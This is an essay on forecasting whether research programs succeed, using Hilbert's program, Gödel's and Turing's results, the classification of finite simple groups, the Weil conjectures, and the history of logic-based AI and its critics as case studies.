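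The most famous critics in the 1920s were L. E. J. Brouwer and Hilbert's former student Hermann Weyl. Brouwer rejected the use of classical logic for infinite collections, including the principle that either all numbers have a given property or some number lacks it. Weyl asked why anyone should care about the consistency of formulas that Hilbert treated as meaningless, and wondered whether they were just "the bloodless ghost of analysis". These objections concern what a consistency proof would be worth and provide little evidence about whether anyone could find one. They were therefore a poor reason to predict that the program would fail, even though it did.

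The difficulties with the consistency proofs were more relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* notes that von Neumann's proof left out the axiom of induction. Just before Ackermann's 1924 paper appeared, he added a footnote that restricted the system so severely that it covered only part of analysis, as von Neumann pointed out in print. Zach's *The Practice of Finitism* (2003) quotes a letter of March 1926 in which Ackermann told Bernays that he had reduced the problem for analysis to a theorem about numbers that seemed "equally hard as the problem itself". This was probably the theorem that Hilbert described two years later as the only remaining task. If so, Ackermann already thought that the remaining task was as hard as the whole problem, but only his correspondents could have known this.

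Von Neumann, a contributor to the program, made the best forecast. In a paper finished by mid-1925 and published in 1927, he wrote that there seemed to be no way to find a general decision procedure, though he had no idea how to prove this. With such a procedure, he argued, anyone could settle any mathematical question by following rules, and mathematics as people knew it would cease to exist. Weyl in 1927 and the English mathematician G. H. Hardy in 1928 also predicted that no procedure would be found. Both were glad of this, Weyl because a procedure would make mathematics trivial and Hardy because it would end mathematicians' work. Heinrich Behmann, a member of Hilbert's group, had seen the same consequence in 1921, but he wanted to find the procedure and called it a "philosophers' stone".

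Disliking the idea of a decision procedure is no evidence against it. A better argument is that a single procedure would have settled, at least in principle, many problems that had each resisted mathematicians for decades or centuries. This isn't conclusive, because a procedure could exist but be far too slow to use. Von Neumann's doubt also extended to completeness, because a complete and consistent system always has a decision procedure. Someone who gave a decision procedure for mathematics a 10 percent chance could not coherently give completeness, or the program as a whole, a better chance, however well the consistency proofs were going.

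### Gödel's theorems

Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem at a conference in Königsberg in September 1930. In a lecture there that month, Hilbert denied that any problem was unsolvable and declared, "We must know, We will know." The theorem applies to any consistent system that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a mechanical procedure could list. For each such system, there is a statement about numbers that the system can neither prove nor refute.

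The proof begins by turning formulas into numbers. Suppose the symbol 0 has the number 1 and the symbol = has the number 3. The formula 0 = 0 then becomes 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270, and factorizing 270 recovers the formula. A derivation is a sequence of formulas, so it gets a number in a similar way. "x is the number of a derivation of formula y" is then a relation between numbers that the system can express.

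Let B(x) be the formula "there is no derivation of the formula obtained by putting the number x in place of the variable in formula number x". Let b be the number of B(x), and let G be the statement B(b). Putting b in place of the variable in formula number b gives G itself, so G is true exactly when the system has no derivation of G.

If the system proved G, some number would represent the derivation. The system could verify this by calculation, which amounts to proving that G is false, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, which means that G is true. As long as the system doesn't prove falsehoods, it cannot refute G either. (J. B. Rosser showed in 1936 that, with a slightly different statement in place of G, consistency alone is enough.)

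The second theorem comes from carrying out part of this argument inside the system. The system can prove "if this system is consistent, then it has no derivation of G", and the second half is equivalent to G. If the system proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent. Hilbert's group believed that all the finitary methods they had used could be formalized in the systems they were studying. If that is right, no finitary proof of those systems' consistency is possible. The theorem thus rules out a family of methods, as the barrier results of complexity theory later did for other problems.

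Von Neumann was in the audience at Königsberg and saw at once that the first theorem mattered for Hilbert's program. Soon afterwards he wrote to Gödel that he had found the second theorem, which Gödel had already proved. According to Bernays, von Neumann was certain that the system could formalize every finitary argument. Gödel and Bernays thought this was still open, but from about 1934 almost everyone accepted that the system could formalize the finitary methods in use before Gödel's work.

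In March 1931, von Neumann found the gap in Ackermann's revised proof. The number of corrections the procedure needs can depend on the size of the numbers substituted along the way, and Ackermann had not allowed for this when he argued that the procedure always stops. A month later, Bernays told Gödel that he had checked the proof repeatedly, found it correct, and could not see how to reconcile it with Gödel's result. The gap had gone unnoticed for about four years, and von Neumann found it within six months of hearing a general reason to expect one. The checking that impressed people in 1928 was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed. Bernays was a first-rate logician, but he belonged to the program and expected the proof to work.

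Kripke thinks that Hilbert's followers could have foreseen the program's failure from their own claims. Their method implied that whenever the system proves a statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that A(x, y)", it also proves a particular case A(m, n) for each number m. This claim, K, has the same form. Suppose the system proves K, with a derivation numbered p, and that the particular cases it proves are true. K then implies that there is a derivation of a case of K for p itself. Let q be the smallest number of such a derivation. Derivation q proves that a particular number n also represents a derivation of a case of K for p. But n must be smaller than q, because derivation q contains n. This contradicts the choice of q, so the system cannot prove K if the particular cases it proves are true.

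The argument is short, but it uses Gödel's numbering, which was new in 1930. Kripke admits he took a surprisingly long time to find it, and he knows of nobody who noticed it in the intervening decades. The argument is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster in 1928 should have foreseen the program's failure.

### No decision procedure

Gödel's theorems did not appear to settle the decision problem. In 1931 the French logician Jacques Herbrand considered a solution unlikely but noted that nobody had proved it impossible. A mathematician can show that a decision procedure exists by describing one, but showing that none exists requires a definition that covers every possible procedure.

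In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently gave such definitions and proved that first-order logic has no decision procedure. Turing's definition was a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The version of the proof now used in textbooks starts by assuming that a machine H can tell whether any given machine will eventually stop on any given input. We could then build a machine D that takes the description of a machine M and uses H to find out whether M stops when given its own description. D runs forever if M stops, and stops if M doesn't. Given its own description, D would stop exactly if it did not stop, so H cannot exist. For each machine and input, there is a logical formula that is provable exactly if the machine stops on that input. A decision procedure for first-order logic could therefore be used to build H, so it cannot exist either.

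Logicians working on the decision problem could prove that a fragment of first-order logic was solvable, but they had no way to prove that one was unsolvable until they had a definition of a mechanical procedure. The steady run of successes in the 1920s was therefore partly due to the tools they had. Even with the definition, they were slow to see how the results were connected. More than thirty years passed before Martin Davis noted that Gödel's first theorem was already enough to show that first-order logic has no decision procedure.

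### What survived

Gerhard Gentzen published a consistency proof for first-order arithmetic in 1936. Like Ackermann, he simplified derivations step by step and had to show that the process always stops. To do so, he gave each derivation a place in an ordering and showed that each step moves to a lower place.

Pairs of whole numbers illustrate the idea if they are ordered by the first number, with the second used only to break ties. A descending sequence can go from (2, 1) to (2, 0) and then jump to (1, 1000000). It must still end, because the second number can fall only finitely many times before the first has to fall. Gentzen used a far longer ordering, called ε₀. If ω is the length of the sequence of whole numbers, ε₀ is the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on.

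Arithmetic cannot prove that every descending sequence in this ordering ends, because it could then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. In 1943 Gentzen showed that arithmetic can prove this for every shorter part of the ordering. Poincaré was partly right, because the consistency proof needs a form of induction stronger than the system's own. Gentzen considered this form "indisputable", but logicians still disagree about whether it is finitary. Ackermann had used induction up to ω^(ω^ω) in 1924 without feeling that he was going beyond finitary reasoning. Hilbert's aim was less precise than it looked, because nobody had settled which methods counted as finitary.

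Harvey Friedman and Stephen Simpson later developed reverse mathematics, which works out which axioms each theorem needs. Its results help show how much of ordinary mathematics Hilbert's program can still justify. For example, the Hahn–Banach theorem, a basic tool of modern analysis, needs only a fairly weak system called WKL₀. If WKL₀ proves that for every x there is a y with A(x, y), where A can be checked by calculation, then so does a much more elementary system that many logicians regard as finitary. The infinite objects in the WKL₀ proof of such a statement are therefore a convenience, as Hilbert had hoped.

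Simpson described such results in 1988 as partial realizations of Hilbert's program, and they cover a good deal of mathematics. Sieg (1998), in *Proof theory*, calls it surprising that most of classical analysis fits into systems that add no new theorems to first-order arithmetic or parts of it. First-order arithmetic cannot prove some true statements about finite objects, such as a version of Ramsey's theorem that Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington studied in 1977. But Zach points out that logicians constructed the known examples to show this limit, and that a great many ordinary theorems about numbers need only weak axioms.

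The program's largest by-product was probably the theory of computation, which grew out of the definitions that Church and Turing needed to prove the decision problem unsolvable. Formalization, the program's first step, also succeeded. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026 is a derivation of the kind Hilbert had in mind, though it is much too long for a person to survey. These mixed results make a forecast from 1928 hard to score. Someone who gave the program an 80 percent chance would get a Brier score of 0.64 if only Hilbert's original aim counts as success, and 0.04 if a partial realization is enough.

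### Why the solved fragments misled

Multiplication, the one operation that Presburger's result seemed to leave out, changes what the language can describe. With addition alone, any set of numbers that a formula can define eventually repeats with a fixed period, as the even numbers do. The squares (0, 1, 4, 9, 16, ...) never do, because the gaps between them keep growing, so no formula in Presburger's language defines them.

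With both addition and multiplication, a formula can describe sequences of any length. For example, the numbers 50 and 2 can represent the sequence 2, 0, 1. The second number gives the divisors 1 + 2 × 1, 1 + 2 × 2 and 1 + 2 × 3, or 3, 5 and 7, and dividing 50 by these leaves remainders 2, 0 and 1. Saying that c has remainder r when divided by m means that c = q × m + r for some q, with r less than m, which takes both multiplication and addition. Gödel used this trick to show that the two operations are enough to describe derivations, and it also works for the steps of a computation. Thoralf Skolem found at about the same time as Presburger that multiplication without addition is also decidable, so the difficulty appears only when the operations are combined.

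Nobody in 1929 could have given this explanation, but a forecaster could have checked whether the solved fragments included anything that mathematicians had found hard. Goldbach's conjecture is easy to state with addition and multiplication, but it cannot be stated with addition alone because the definition of a prime number uses multiplication. Fermat's last theorem cannot be stated with addition alone either. The consistency proofs also left out the main difficulty, since von Neumann's did not cover induction and the substitution method was simple only when terms were not nested.

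The fragments were also likely to be solved whether or not the whole program could succeed. Suppose researchers had a 90 percent chance of solving them by 1929 if a general decision procedure existed, and an 80 percent chance if it did not. Their success would raise the probability that one exists from 50 percent to only 53 percent. The agreement between Ackermann and von Neumann added little to the case for consistency, because both used versions of the same substitution method.

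Hilbert's aims were precise enough for Gödel, Church and Turing to prove that parts of the program were impossible, but that precision was not evidence that he would reach them. Within about ten years of the Hamburg lectures, logicians knew they had to change their approach, and five years later Gentzen had a new consistency proof. String theorists, whose aim is less precise, still don't know whether their program can succeed.

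## When a plan is followed to the end: finite simple groups and the Weil conjectures

Hilbert's program could be divided into steps, but its central aim was unreachable. Two later mathematical programs could also be divided into steps, and both achieved their aims. Mathematicians classified the finite simple groups by following the outline of a plan while replacing many of its details. For the Weil conjectures, Pierre Deligne finished the proof without the step that the plan's author had thought most urgent.

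### Taking symmetry apart

A group is a collection of transformations in which doing any two in succession gives another member, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) gives the example of a cube, which has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same, because any of its six faces can end up on top in any of four orientations. This group can be split into two smaller groups, whose sizes multiply to 24. Each rotation rearranges the three lines that join the centres of opposite faces. The 6 possible rearrangements form one group, and the 4 rotations that keep every line in place form the other. Both can be split again, and the process ends with groups of 2, 2, 2 and 3 members. Groups like these, which cannot be split further, are called simple groups.

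The 60 rotations of a regular dodecahedron form a simple group, the smallest apart from those with a prime number of members. Every finite group breaks down into a fixed collection of simple groups, much as every whole number breaks down into prime factors, so a complete list of finite simple groups would be useful throughout the study of finite groups. The list consists of the groups with a prime number of members, the alternating groups (half of all the rearrangements of five or more objects), the groups of Lie type (built mostly from matrices over finite number systems), and 26 sporadic groups that fit into no family. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ members. Much of the difficulty was in proving that the list was complete.

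Richard Brauer proposed a way to do this in 1954. He would pick an involution, an element that undoes itself, such as a half turn, and look at its centralizer, the set of all elements that commute with it. In the dodecahedron's group, a half turn commutes with exactly four rotations: itself, two other half turns and the rotation that moves nothing. No other finite simple group has an involution whose centralizer has four members, so anyone who found such an involution in an unknown finite simple group could identify the group. According to Aschbacher (2016), in *Daniel Gorenstein*, Brauer based the proposal on a theorem by him and K. A. Fowler that only finitely many finite simple groups can share a given involution centralizer.

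Brauer's strategy is useless for a group without involutions. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every finite simple group has an even number of members, unless the number is an odd prime. A group with an even number of members always contains an involution, so the strategy could now be tried on all the remaining simple groups. Their paper ran to 255 pages, and Solomon (1995) recalls in *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification* that its methods became almost indispensable for further work on the problem. The theorem was better evidence that the program would succeed than the fragments Hilbert's group had solved, because it removed an obstacle that the whole program had to get past.

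### Gorenstein's plan

In lectures at Chicago in 1972, Daniel Gorenstein set out a 16-step plan for finishing the classification. The strategy sorts simple groups into four types. A group is odd or even depending on whether its involutions behave like those in matrix groups over a number system with an odd or an even number of elements, and small or large depending roughly on the size of the matrices. For the large odd groups, Gorenstein wanted to prove that some involution has a centralizer closely resembling one in a known simple group, and then to show for each such centralizer that the whole group is a known one. Different people could work on different centralizers, and many of the resulting theorems would be worth having even if nobody completed the list.

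Aschbacher remembers that some senior group theorists considered the plan "science fiction". Solomon writes that in 1972 no leading group theorist except Gorenstein believed the classification would be finished that century. By 1976, almost everyone thought the problem was essentially solved. Aschbacher and Solomon both took part in the work and wrote decades later, so they may have overstated how widespread the doubt was.

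Solomon gives most of the credit for the change of mood to Michael Aschbacher, who had made rapid progress on several of the hardest parts. Ronan, in *The Classification*, describes him as short-cutting many of Gorenstein's planned steps. Solomon says that several important points of the plan were obsolete within months, while Aschbacher calls the plan remarkably close to the eventual proof. These two judgements are compatible. Gorenstein correctly foresaw, for example, that in the even case the argument would have to switch from involutions to elements of some odd order, but he suggested order 3, and the order had to be chosen more carefully for each group. Because the steps were separate, his colleagues could replace one without redoing the others.

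By 1978 Gorenstein was making more specific forecasts. In a Helsinki lecture that year, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, he estimated that the proof would cover at least 5,000 journal pages, of which perhaps 80 percent existed. One major theorem still had a single family and 16 individual cases open, and he expected these to take about a year. He was too optimistic about the length. He later put the full proof at between 5,000 and 10,000 pages, and Axiom puts it at roughly 15,000. But he correctly predicted that the existing pages contained many local errors and that the first job after the classification would be to re-examine the whole proof.

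### A signal that pointed the other way

Émile Mathieu found five sporadic groups in the nineteenth century. Between 1965 and 1975, mathematicians found the other 21, or about two a year. An observer in the early 1970s could reasonably have thought the list would never end. Even in 1978, Gorenstein admitted that nobody had a coherent explanation of these groups.

The discoveries were weaker evidence against the plan than they looked. Zvonimir Janko found his four groups by studying centralizers of involutions, which was the plan's own method. A systematic search will turn up whatever groups exist, so a run of new ones was likely whether or not the list was about to end. Most of the finished work also remained valid when a new group was found, although Ronan notes that mathematicians had to check whether the group could appear as a cross-section of some group still unknown.

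The end of the run of discoveries was more informative. If discoveries had continued at random at two a year, the chance of none in the two and a half years to mid-1978 would have been e⁻⁵, or less than 1 percent. In *An Introduction to the Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, written in spring 1978, Aschbacher (1979) counted 24 sporadic groups and reported "overwhelming evidence" for two more. Both were later shown to exist, which completed the list at 26.

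### When was it finished?

In *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher dated the completion of the proof to the summer of 1980. Gorenstein dated it to February 1981, and popular accounts often give 1983. All these dates were premature, because nobody had published a full treatment of the quasithin groups, the small groups of even type. Geoff Mason had abandoned an almost complete 800-page typescript on them because he believed a newer method would soon produce a better proof. In 1989 someone noticed that the typescript left out some small subcases. Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a proof in 2004, in two volumes totaling 1,221 pages.

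The proof's parts were separable, which let Aschbacher replace steps but had also made the gap easy to miss. The proof was spread over hundreds of papers, and he doubts that anyone, except possibly Gorenstein, had a detailed outline of the whole in 1981. Even the 2004 version contained mistakes. In October 2026, Axiom, a company that builds AI systems for mathematics, released a complete proof in Lean, which its AI agents had written in 24 days. The classification was correct, but the work exposed 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, used a different argument.

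Who forecast better in 1972 depends on when the classification counts as finished. If it was finished in 1981, Gorenstein was right and the colleagues who thought it would not happen that century were badly wrong. If it was 2004, those colleagues were right, though almost certainly not because they foresaw trouble with quasithin groups.

### Counting points

André Weil published his conjectures in 1949. They concern the number of solutions that equations have in finite number systems. Take y² = x³ + x + 1 in arithmetic modulo 5, where only the remainder after division by 5 matters. If x is 0, the right side is 1, which is the square of both 1 and 4, so there are two solutions. There are also two each for x = 2, 3 and 4, and none for x = 1. Geometers add one point at infinity, which makes 9. The five remainders also sit inside larger number systems with 25, 125 and, in general, 5ⁿ elements,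 and one formula gives the number of points in all of them:

Nₙ = 5ⁿ + 1 − αⁿ − βⁿ

Here α and β are (−3 ± √−11)/2, and the first three counts are 9, 27 and 108. Both α and β have absolute value √5, so the count is always within 2√(5ⁿ) of 5ⁿ + 1.

Weil conjectured that something similar holds in any number of dimensions, for shapes that are smooth and include their points at infinity. If the smallest number system has q elements, the counts should be sums and differences of nth powers of certain fixed numbers. These numbers should come in symmetrical pairs, and the absolute value of each should be one of 1, √q, q, q√q and so on. The number of them with each absolute value should equal the number of holes of the matching dimension in the corresponding shape over the complex numbers. In the example, that shape is the surface of a doughnut, whose one piece, two independent loops and one enclosed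 cavity correspond to 1, the pair α and β, and 5. The claim about absolute values is an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis and was the hardest part to prove.

Weil had already proved all of this for curves, and the match with holes suggested how to prove the rest. In arithmetic modulo 5, x⁵ always equals x (2⁵ is 32, which leaves remainder 2), so the points to be counted are the ones that stay fixed when every coordinate is raised to the fifth power. For ordinary shapes, Solomon Lefschetz's formula counts the fixed points of a map from its effect on cohomology, an algebraic record of the shape's holes. Mathematicians needed a cohomology that would make the same formula work over finite number systems.

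### Grothendieck's route and Deligne's

Alexander Grothendieck made this one of the main goals of his rebuilding of algebraic geometry, and in the early 1960s he, Michael Artin and others constructed the tool they needed, étale cohomology. With it they proved the counting formula and the symmetry. Bernard Dwork had already proved part of the conjectures, that a formula of this kind exists, without using cohomology. To settle the only remaining part, the sizes, Grothendieck proposed the standard conjectures, which are that certain lower-dimensional shapes exist inside a given one and that the numbers describing how they intersect satisfy a positivity condition. Weil's proof for curves had relied on a similar condition, so this route was a natural generalization of the case already solved. In 1969 Grothendieck ranked proving the standard conjectures among the most urgent tasks in algebraic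 geometry.

Deligne, his former student, published a proof about the sizes in 1974 that did not use them. He kept étale cohomology, cut each shape into a family of slices of lower dimension, and adapted a method that Robert Rankin had used in number theory in 1939. For a shape of even dimension d, this showed that the numbers belonging to its d-dimensional holes satisfy

|α| ≤ √q × q^(d/2)

which is too weak by a factor of √q. But if α is one of these numbers for a shape, αᵏ is one for the product of k copies of it, which has dimension kd. Applying the weak bound to the product and taking kth roots gives

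|α| ≤ q^(1/(2k)) × q^(d/2)

With q = 5, the excess factor is 2.24 for one copy and 1.008 for a hundred. Since the number of copies, k, can be arbitrarily large, |α| is at most q^(d/2). The symmetry pairs α with q^d/α, so |α| is also at least q^(d/2).

Later in 1974, Nicholas Katz and William Messing used Deligne's theorem to prove one of the standard conjectures over finite number systems. Grothendieck had planned to prove the standard conjectures first and derive Deligne's theorem from them. Fifty years later, the main standard conjectures were still open in general. In September 2026, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* that the company was close to solving the Hodge conjecture. A proof would imply the standard conjectures over the complex numbers but would not directly settle them over finite number systems, where Grothendieck needed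 them.

### The aim and the route

A forecaster in 1970 who doubted that anyone would soon prove the standard conjectures would have been right, and would have been wrong to conclude that the Weil conjectures were out of reach. Let r be the chance that the planned route works, and s the chance that some other route works if it doesn't. The chance of reaching the aim is then

r + (1 − r)s

If a plan has a 20 percent chance of working (r), and the aim has a 50 percent chance of being reached another way if the plan fails (s), the aim has a 60 percent chance overall. Criticism of one step in the plan lowers r, but it lowers s only if the same difficulty would block the alternatives too. Gödel's second theorem blocked the alternatives to Hilbert's plan because it covered every finitary method that his group knew how to formalize.

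Separable steps can raise s, since people who abandon one step can keep the others. Deligne needed étale cohomology as much as Grothendieck did, and Aschbacher's shortcuts relied on theorems that Gorenstein and others had already proved. Two famous successes cannot show how often this happens, but they suggest asking whether each finished step in a young program would still be useful if the next planned step failed. The answer for Weil's work on curves is mixed, because it was a good sign that the conjectures were true, but the route it suggested to Grothendieck was not the one that led to a proof.

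## Does success on small problems carry over? Logic-based AI and neural networks

Early researchers in artificial intelligence had no list of what remained to be solved, whereas group theorists working on the classification knew roughly which cases they still had to settle. The AI researchers' evidence consisted mostly of machines that solved small problems, and nobody knew whether the same methods would work on large ones. Two rival research programs faced this doubt at the same time. Supporters of logic-based AI wanted a machine to store its knowledge as sentences of formal logic and deduce from them what to do. Supporters of neural networks wanted to train networks of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, by adjusting the strength of the connections between them. By 1970 most AI researchers had turned away from neural networks, which are now the basis of nearly all advanced AI.

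### A trip to the airport

John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, proposed the logic-based approach at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958. He described a system called the Advice Taker, which people would improve by telling it facts instead of rewriting its code. In his example, a man sits at his desk at home and wants to go to the airport. The system starts with sentences such as

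at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home), at(home, county), at(airport, county)

It also has general rules. If x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. A person can walk between any two places in a walkable area, such as the home, and someone at the car can drive between any two places in a drivable area, such as the county. The desk and the car are both at home, so the man can walk to the car. Home and the airport are both in the county, so he can then drive to the airport. Since he wants to be at the airport, the system concludes do(go(desk, car, walking)). McCarthy worked this out by hand because the Advice Taker did not exist yet.

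The philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel told the meeting that the paper belonged in a journal of half-baked ideas. In the printed *Discussion of the Paper*, he objected that the conclusion did not follow, since a taxi might be cheaper or the man might cancel his flight, and that the example ignored time altogether. He thought a sound deduction would have to be more complex "by many orders of magnitude". He considered the decisive question to be how a machine that stored millions of facts would pick out the few that mattered.

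McCarthy accepted that practical problems would need a more complex model. But he argued that the small example already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that once researchers had solved them, they could easily add complexity. If he was right, success with the airport problem would be strong evidence for the whole research program. But he had chosen the premises himself, so the example left out the difficulty that Bar-Hillel considered decisive. Oliver Selfridge, a pattern recognition researcher, defended McCarthy, arguing that what mattered was whether McCarthy could amend the system until it worked, which nobody knew yet.

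### What stays the same, and where to search

In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described what they called the frame problem, a difficulty that arises even in tiny examples. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) illustrates it with a man, John, who wakes up and then eats breakfast. One axiom states that people who wake up are awake in the resulting situation. Anyone would assume that John is still awake after breakfast, but this doesn't follow from the axiom, because classical logic allows any event to change any fact.

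Someone therefore has to add an axiom that people who are awake stay awake when they eat breakfast, and a similar axiom for every other fact that an event doesn't change. Suppose a model has 100 facts and 50 kinds of event, and each kind of event changes two facts. The model needs 100 axioms for what changes and 4,900 for what stays the same.

Deduction was also difficult. In 1965 J. A. Robinson published resolution, a method of proof that a computer can carry out with a single rule. The rule derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C". To prove a statement, the computer adds the statement's negation to the known facts and searches for a contradiction. Suppose the first fact is that the man is at home, and the second is that either he is not at home or he can walk to the car. To prove that he can walk to the car, the computer adds the statement that he can't. Applying the rule to this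 statement and the second fact gives "he is not at home", which contradicts the first fact.

Robinson proved that if a statement follows from the facts, an exhaustive search will eventually prove it, but the search may take far too long. If every pair of sentences yielded one new sentence, 20 sentences would grow to 210 after one round, about 22,000 after two and about 240 million after three. Most pairs yield nothing, so real growth is slower, but irrelevant facts still add useless combinations. A machine that knew more would therefore tend to reason more slowly. Robinson's theorem was an achievement, but it did not answer Bar-Hillel's question.

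### Optimists and critics

The most famous forecast from this period came from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell. Their program, the Logic Theorist, had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a founding work of modern logic. It relied more on heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow the search, than on a complete method like Robinson's. In a lecture Simon gave in November 1957, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics valued. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or, in the full wording Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote, of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

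None of this had happened by 1967. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) notes that a computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, after many doublings of computing power. The prediction about a theorem arguably came true in 1996, when William McCune's theorem prover settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question from the 1930s. Psychologists never adopted computer programs as the standard form of their theories.

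Simon and Newell knew the evidence well, and they told their audience that successful examples were "still very few". But they wrongly assumed that progress would be as fast on harder problems as it had been on those examples. All four of their predictions depended on that assumption, which makes it less surprising that all four failed together.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked such reasoning in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, and in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that an early success does not show how far away the goal is, just as climbing a tree is not progress towards the moon. He also held that intelligence depends on bodily skill and on a background of understanding that nobody can write down as rules. His forecast for rule-based AI held up for decades, and Dreyfus (1992) reissued the book as *What Computers Still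 Can't Do*. But he doubted that neural networks would generalise as people do unless they had something like human bodies and needs. Networks have since learned a great deal of common sense from text alone, and his reasons did not help anyone see which approach would work.

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He blamed its disappointments largely on the combinatorial explosion, the growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger. He expected automation of specific tasks and computer models of the brain to do well, and general-purpose robots to disappoint. McCarthy replied that AI researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning and that controlling it was a large part of their work. British funding for AI fell sharply after the report. Over the next 25 years, specialised systems found uses while general-purpose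 robots did not, so Lighthill's forecast was fairly good. It was also easier to test than Dreyfus's, because a researcher could measure how much a system slowed as the problem grew.

Douglas Lenat thought the main obstacle was a shortage of facts. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand until it knew enough to learn the rest by reading. An early estimate put this at about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. In 1990 his team argued that the project might finish within another five years. By the time Lenat died in 2023, Cyc had taken roughly 2,000 person-years and contained tens of millions of statements, and people were still adding to it. Businesses found uses for it, but it never reached the point where reading could replace most of the handwork. Lenat had no record of similar projects to start from, and he couldn't tell from the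 first few thousand rules how many more he would need.

### The Yale shooting problem

While Lenat collected facts, other logicists (supporters of logic-based AI) tried to remove the need for thousands of frame axioms. They developed nonmonotonic logics, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion, so a machine can assume that things are normal until it learns otherwise. For the frame problem, McCarthy proposed a single axiom that a fact true before an event is still true after it, unless the fact is abnormal with respect to that event. His method, circumscription, then accepts a history only if its set of abnormalities is minimal, meaning that no other history fits the axioms with only some of those abnormalities and no new ones.

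Hanks and McDermott at Yale tried this on a very short story. A man is alive, and someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots him. The axioms state that loading a gun makes it loaded, and that shooting a man with a loaded gun kills him, which counts as an abnormality because he would normally stay alive. In the history everyone expects, the gun stays loaded during the wait and the man dies, and his death is the only abnormality.

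But the axioms also allow a history in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the man survives. The only abnormality in that history is the unloading. Neither history's set of abnormalities contains the other's, so circumscription rules out neither. Because a conclusion must hold in every remaining history, the machine can't conclude that the man is dead. Hanks and McDermott got the same result with two other nonmonotonic logics, one of which McDermott had helped to invent.

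Logicists already knew that two default rules could conflict. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, these rules cannot determine whether Richard Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist. The shooting story was more troubling because it has only one default rule, and people have no doubt about the answer.

Yoav Shoham and Vladimir Lifschitz each proposed a repair almost at once. Shoham's was to choose the history in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which picks out the expected history because the shot comes after the wait. Lifschitz changed circumscription so that it could give priority to avoiding earlier abnormalities. Hanks and McDermott were unimpressed. Circumscription had been attractive because one simple addition to logic was supposed to give the right conclusions in any subject. Now researchers were looking for a special axiom to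 justify conclusions they had already reached some other way.

Their complaint resembles Lakatos's objection to ad hoc repairs, and it suggests trying each repair on a new problem. Baker and Ginsberg's *Temporal Projection and Explanation* (1989) describes a variant in which someone fires a gun at Fred and then waits, after which Fred is dead. People conclude that the gun was loaded, but ordinary circumscription does not support that conclusion. Shoham's preference for late changes does even worse, because it favours a history in which the gun was empty and Fred died for no reason during the wait, which puts his death later.

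### McDermott changes sides

McDermott had been a committed logicist. *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans* (McDermott, 1982) used logic to analyze causes, plans and the persistence of facts, and Reichgelt (1987) names him alongside McCarthy and Hayes as someone who had held that position. In 1987 he rejected logicism in "A Critique of Pure Reason".

The logicists planned to write down what people know before deciding how a machine would use it. Without a working system to test, they could check their axioms only by seeing what followed from them. That check is useful if much of thinking is deduction, but McDermott had come to believe that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". For example, someone who finds an empty soda cup and works out how it got there is guessing at an explanation that the evidence does not guarantee. McDermott considered several defences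 of the logicist plan, including the hope that nonmonotonic logic would cover the remaining kinds of inference, and found none convincing. He concluded that researchers could not put off writing programs that reason.

McCarthy wrote a reply, *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986). His group had produced two new formalisms that solved the shooting problem within months, and he promised that "We logicists will keep at it". He thought only a much better method that was not logic in disguise could beat them. He also conceded that nobody had yet written down what people know independently of how they use it, and that serious problems remained even in toy worlds. These concessions are more informative than the solved puzzle, because in 1958 he had expected that solving the small cases would make the large ones easy, and 28 years later researchers were still working on the small cases.

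A draft from the same month, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), defends the slow pace by arguing that whenever some aspect of the world became part of deductive mathematics, such as geometry, probability or the behaviour of algorithms, this took many years of foundational work and "painfully slow progress". This is a fair point, because it means slow progress was likely even if the research program was going to succeed. But these examples are all successes, so they can't supply a base rate for how often attempts to formalise a subject succeed.

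Other AI researchers mostly argued about how far McDermott should have gone. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with him but thought he was too pessimistic about writing down knowledge first. Doyle himself objected that logicism ignored how many valid deductions are a waste of effort. He argued that two machines with the same beliefs could be intelligent or stupid depending on their goals, so a theory of reasoning has to cover which inferences are worth making. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought McDermott had not gone far enough, and compared him to a child who has stopped believing in Santa Claus but wishes someone would prove him wrong.

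In *Rigor mortis*, Birnbaum (1991) credited the logicists with focusing attention on the content of knowledge. But he pointed out that under their theory of meaning, a single error that introduces a contradiction into a store of knowledge makes all of it meaningless. People, however, can still think while holding some conflicting beliefs.

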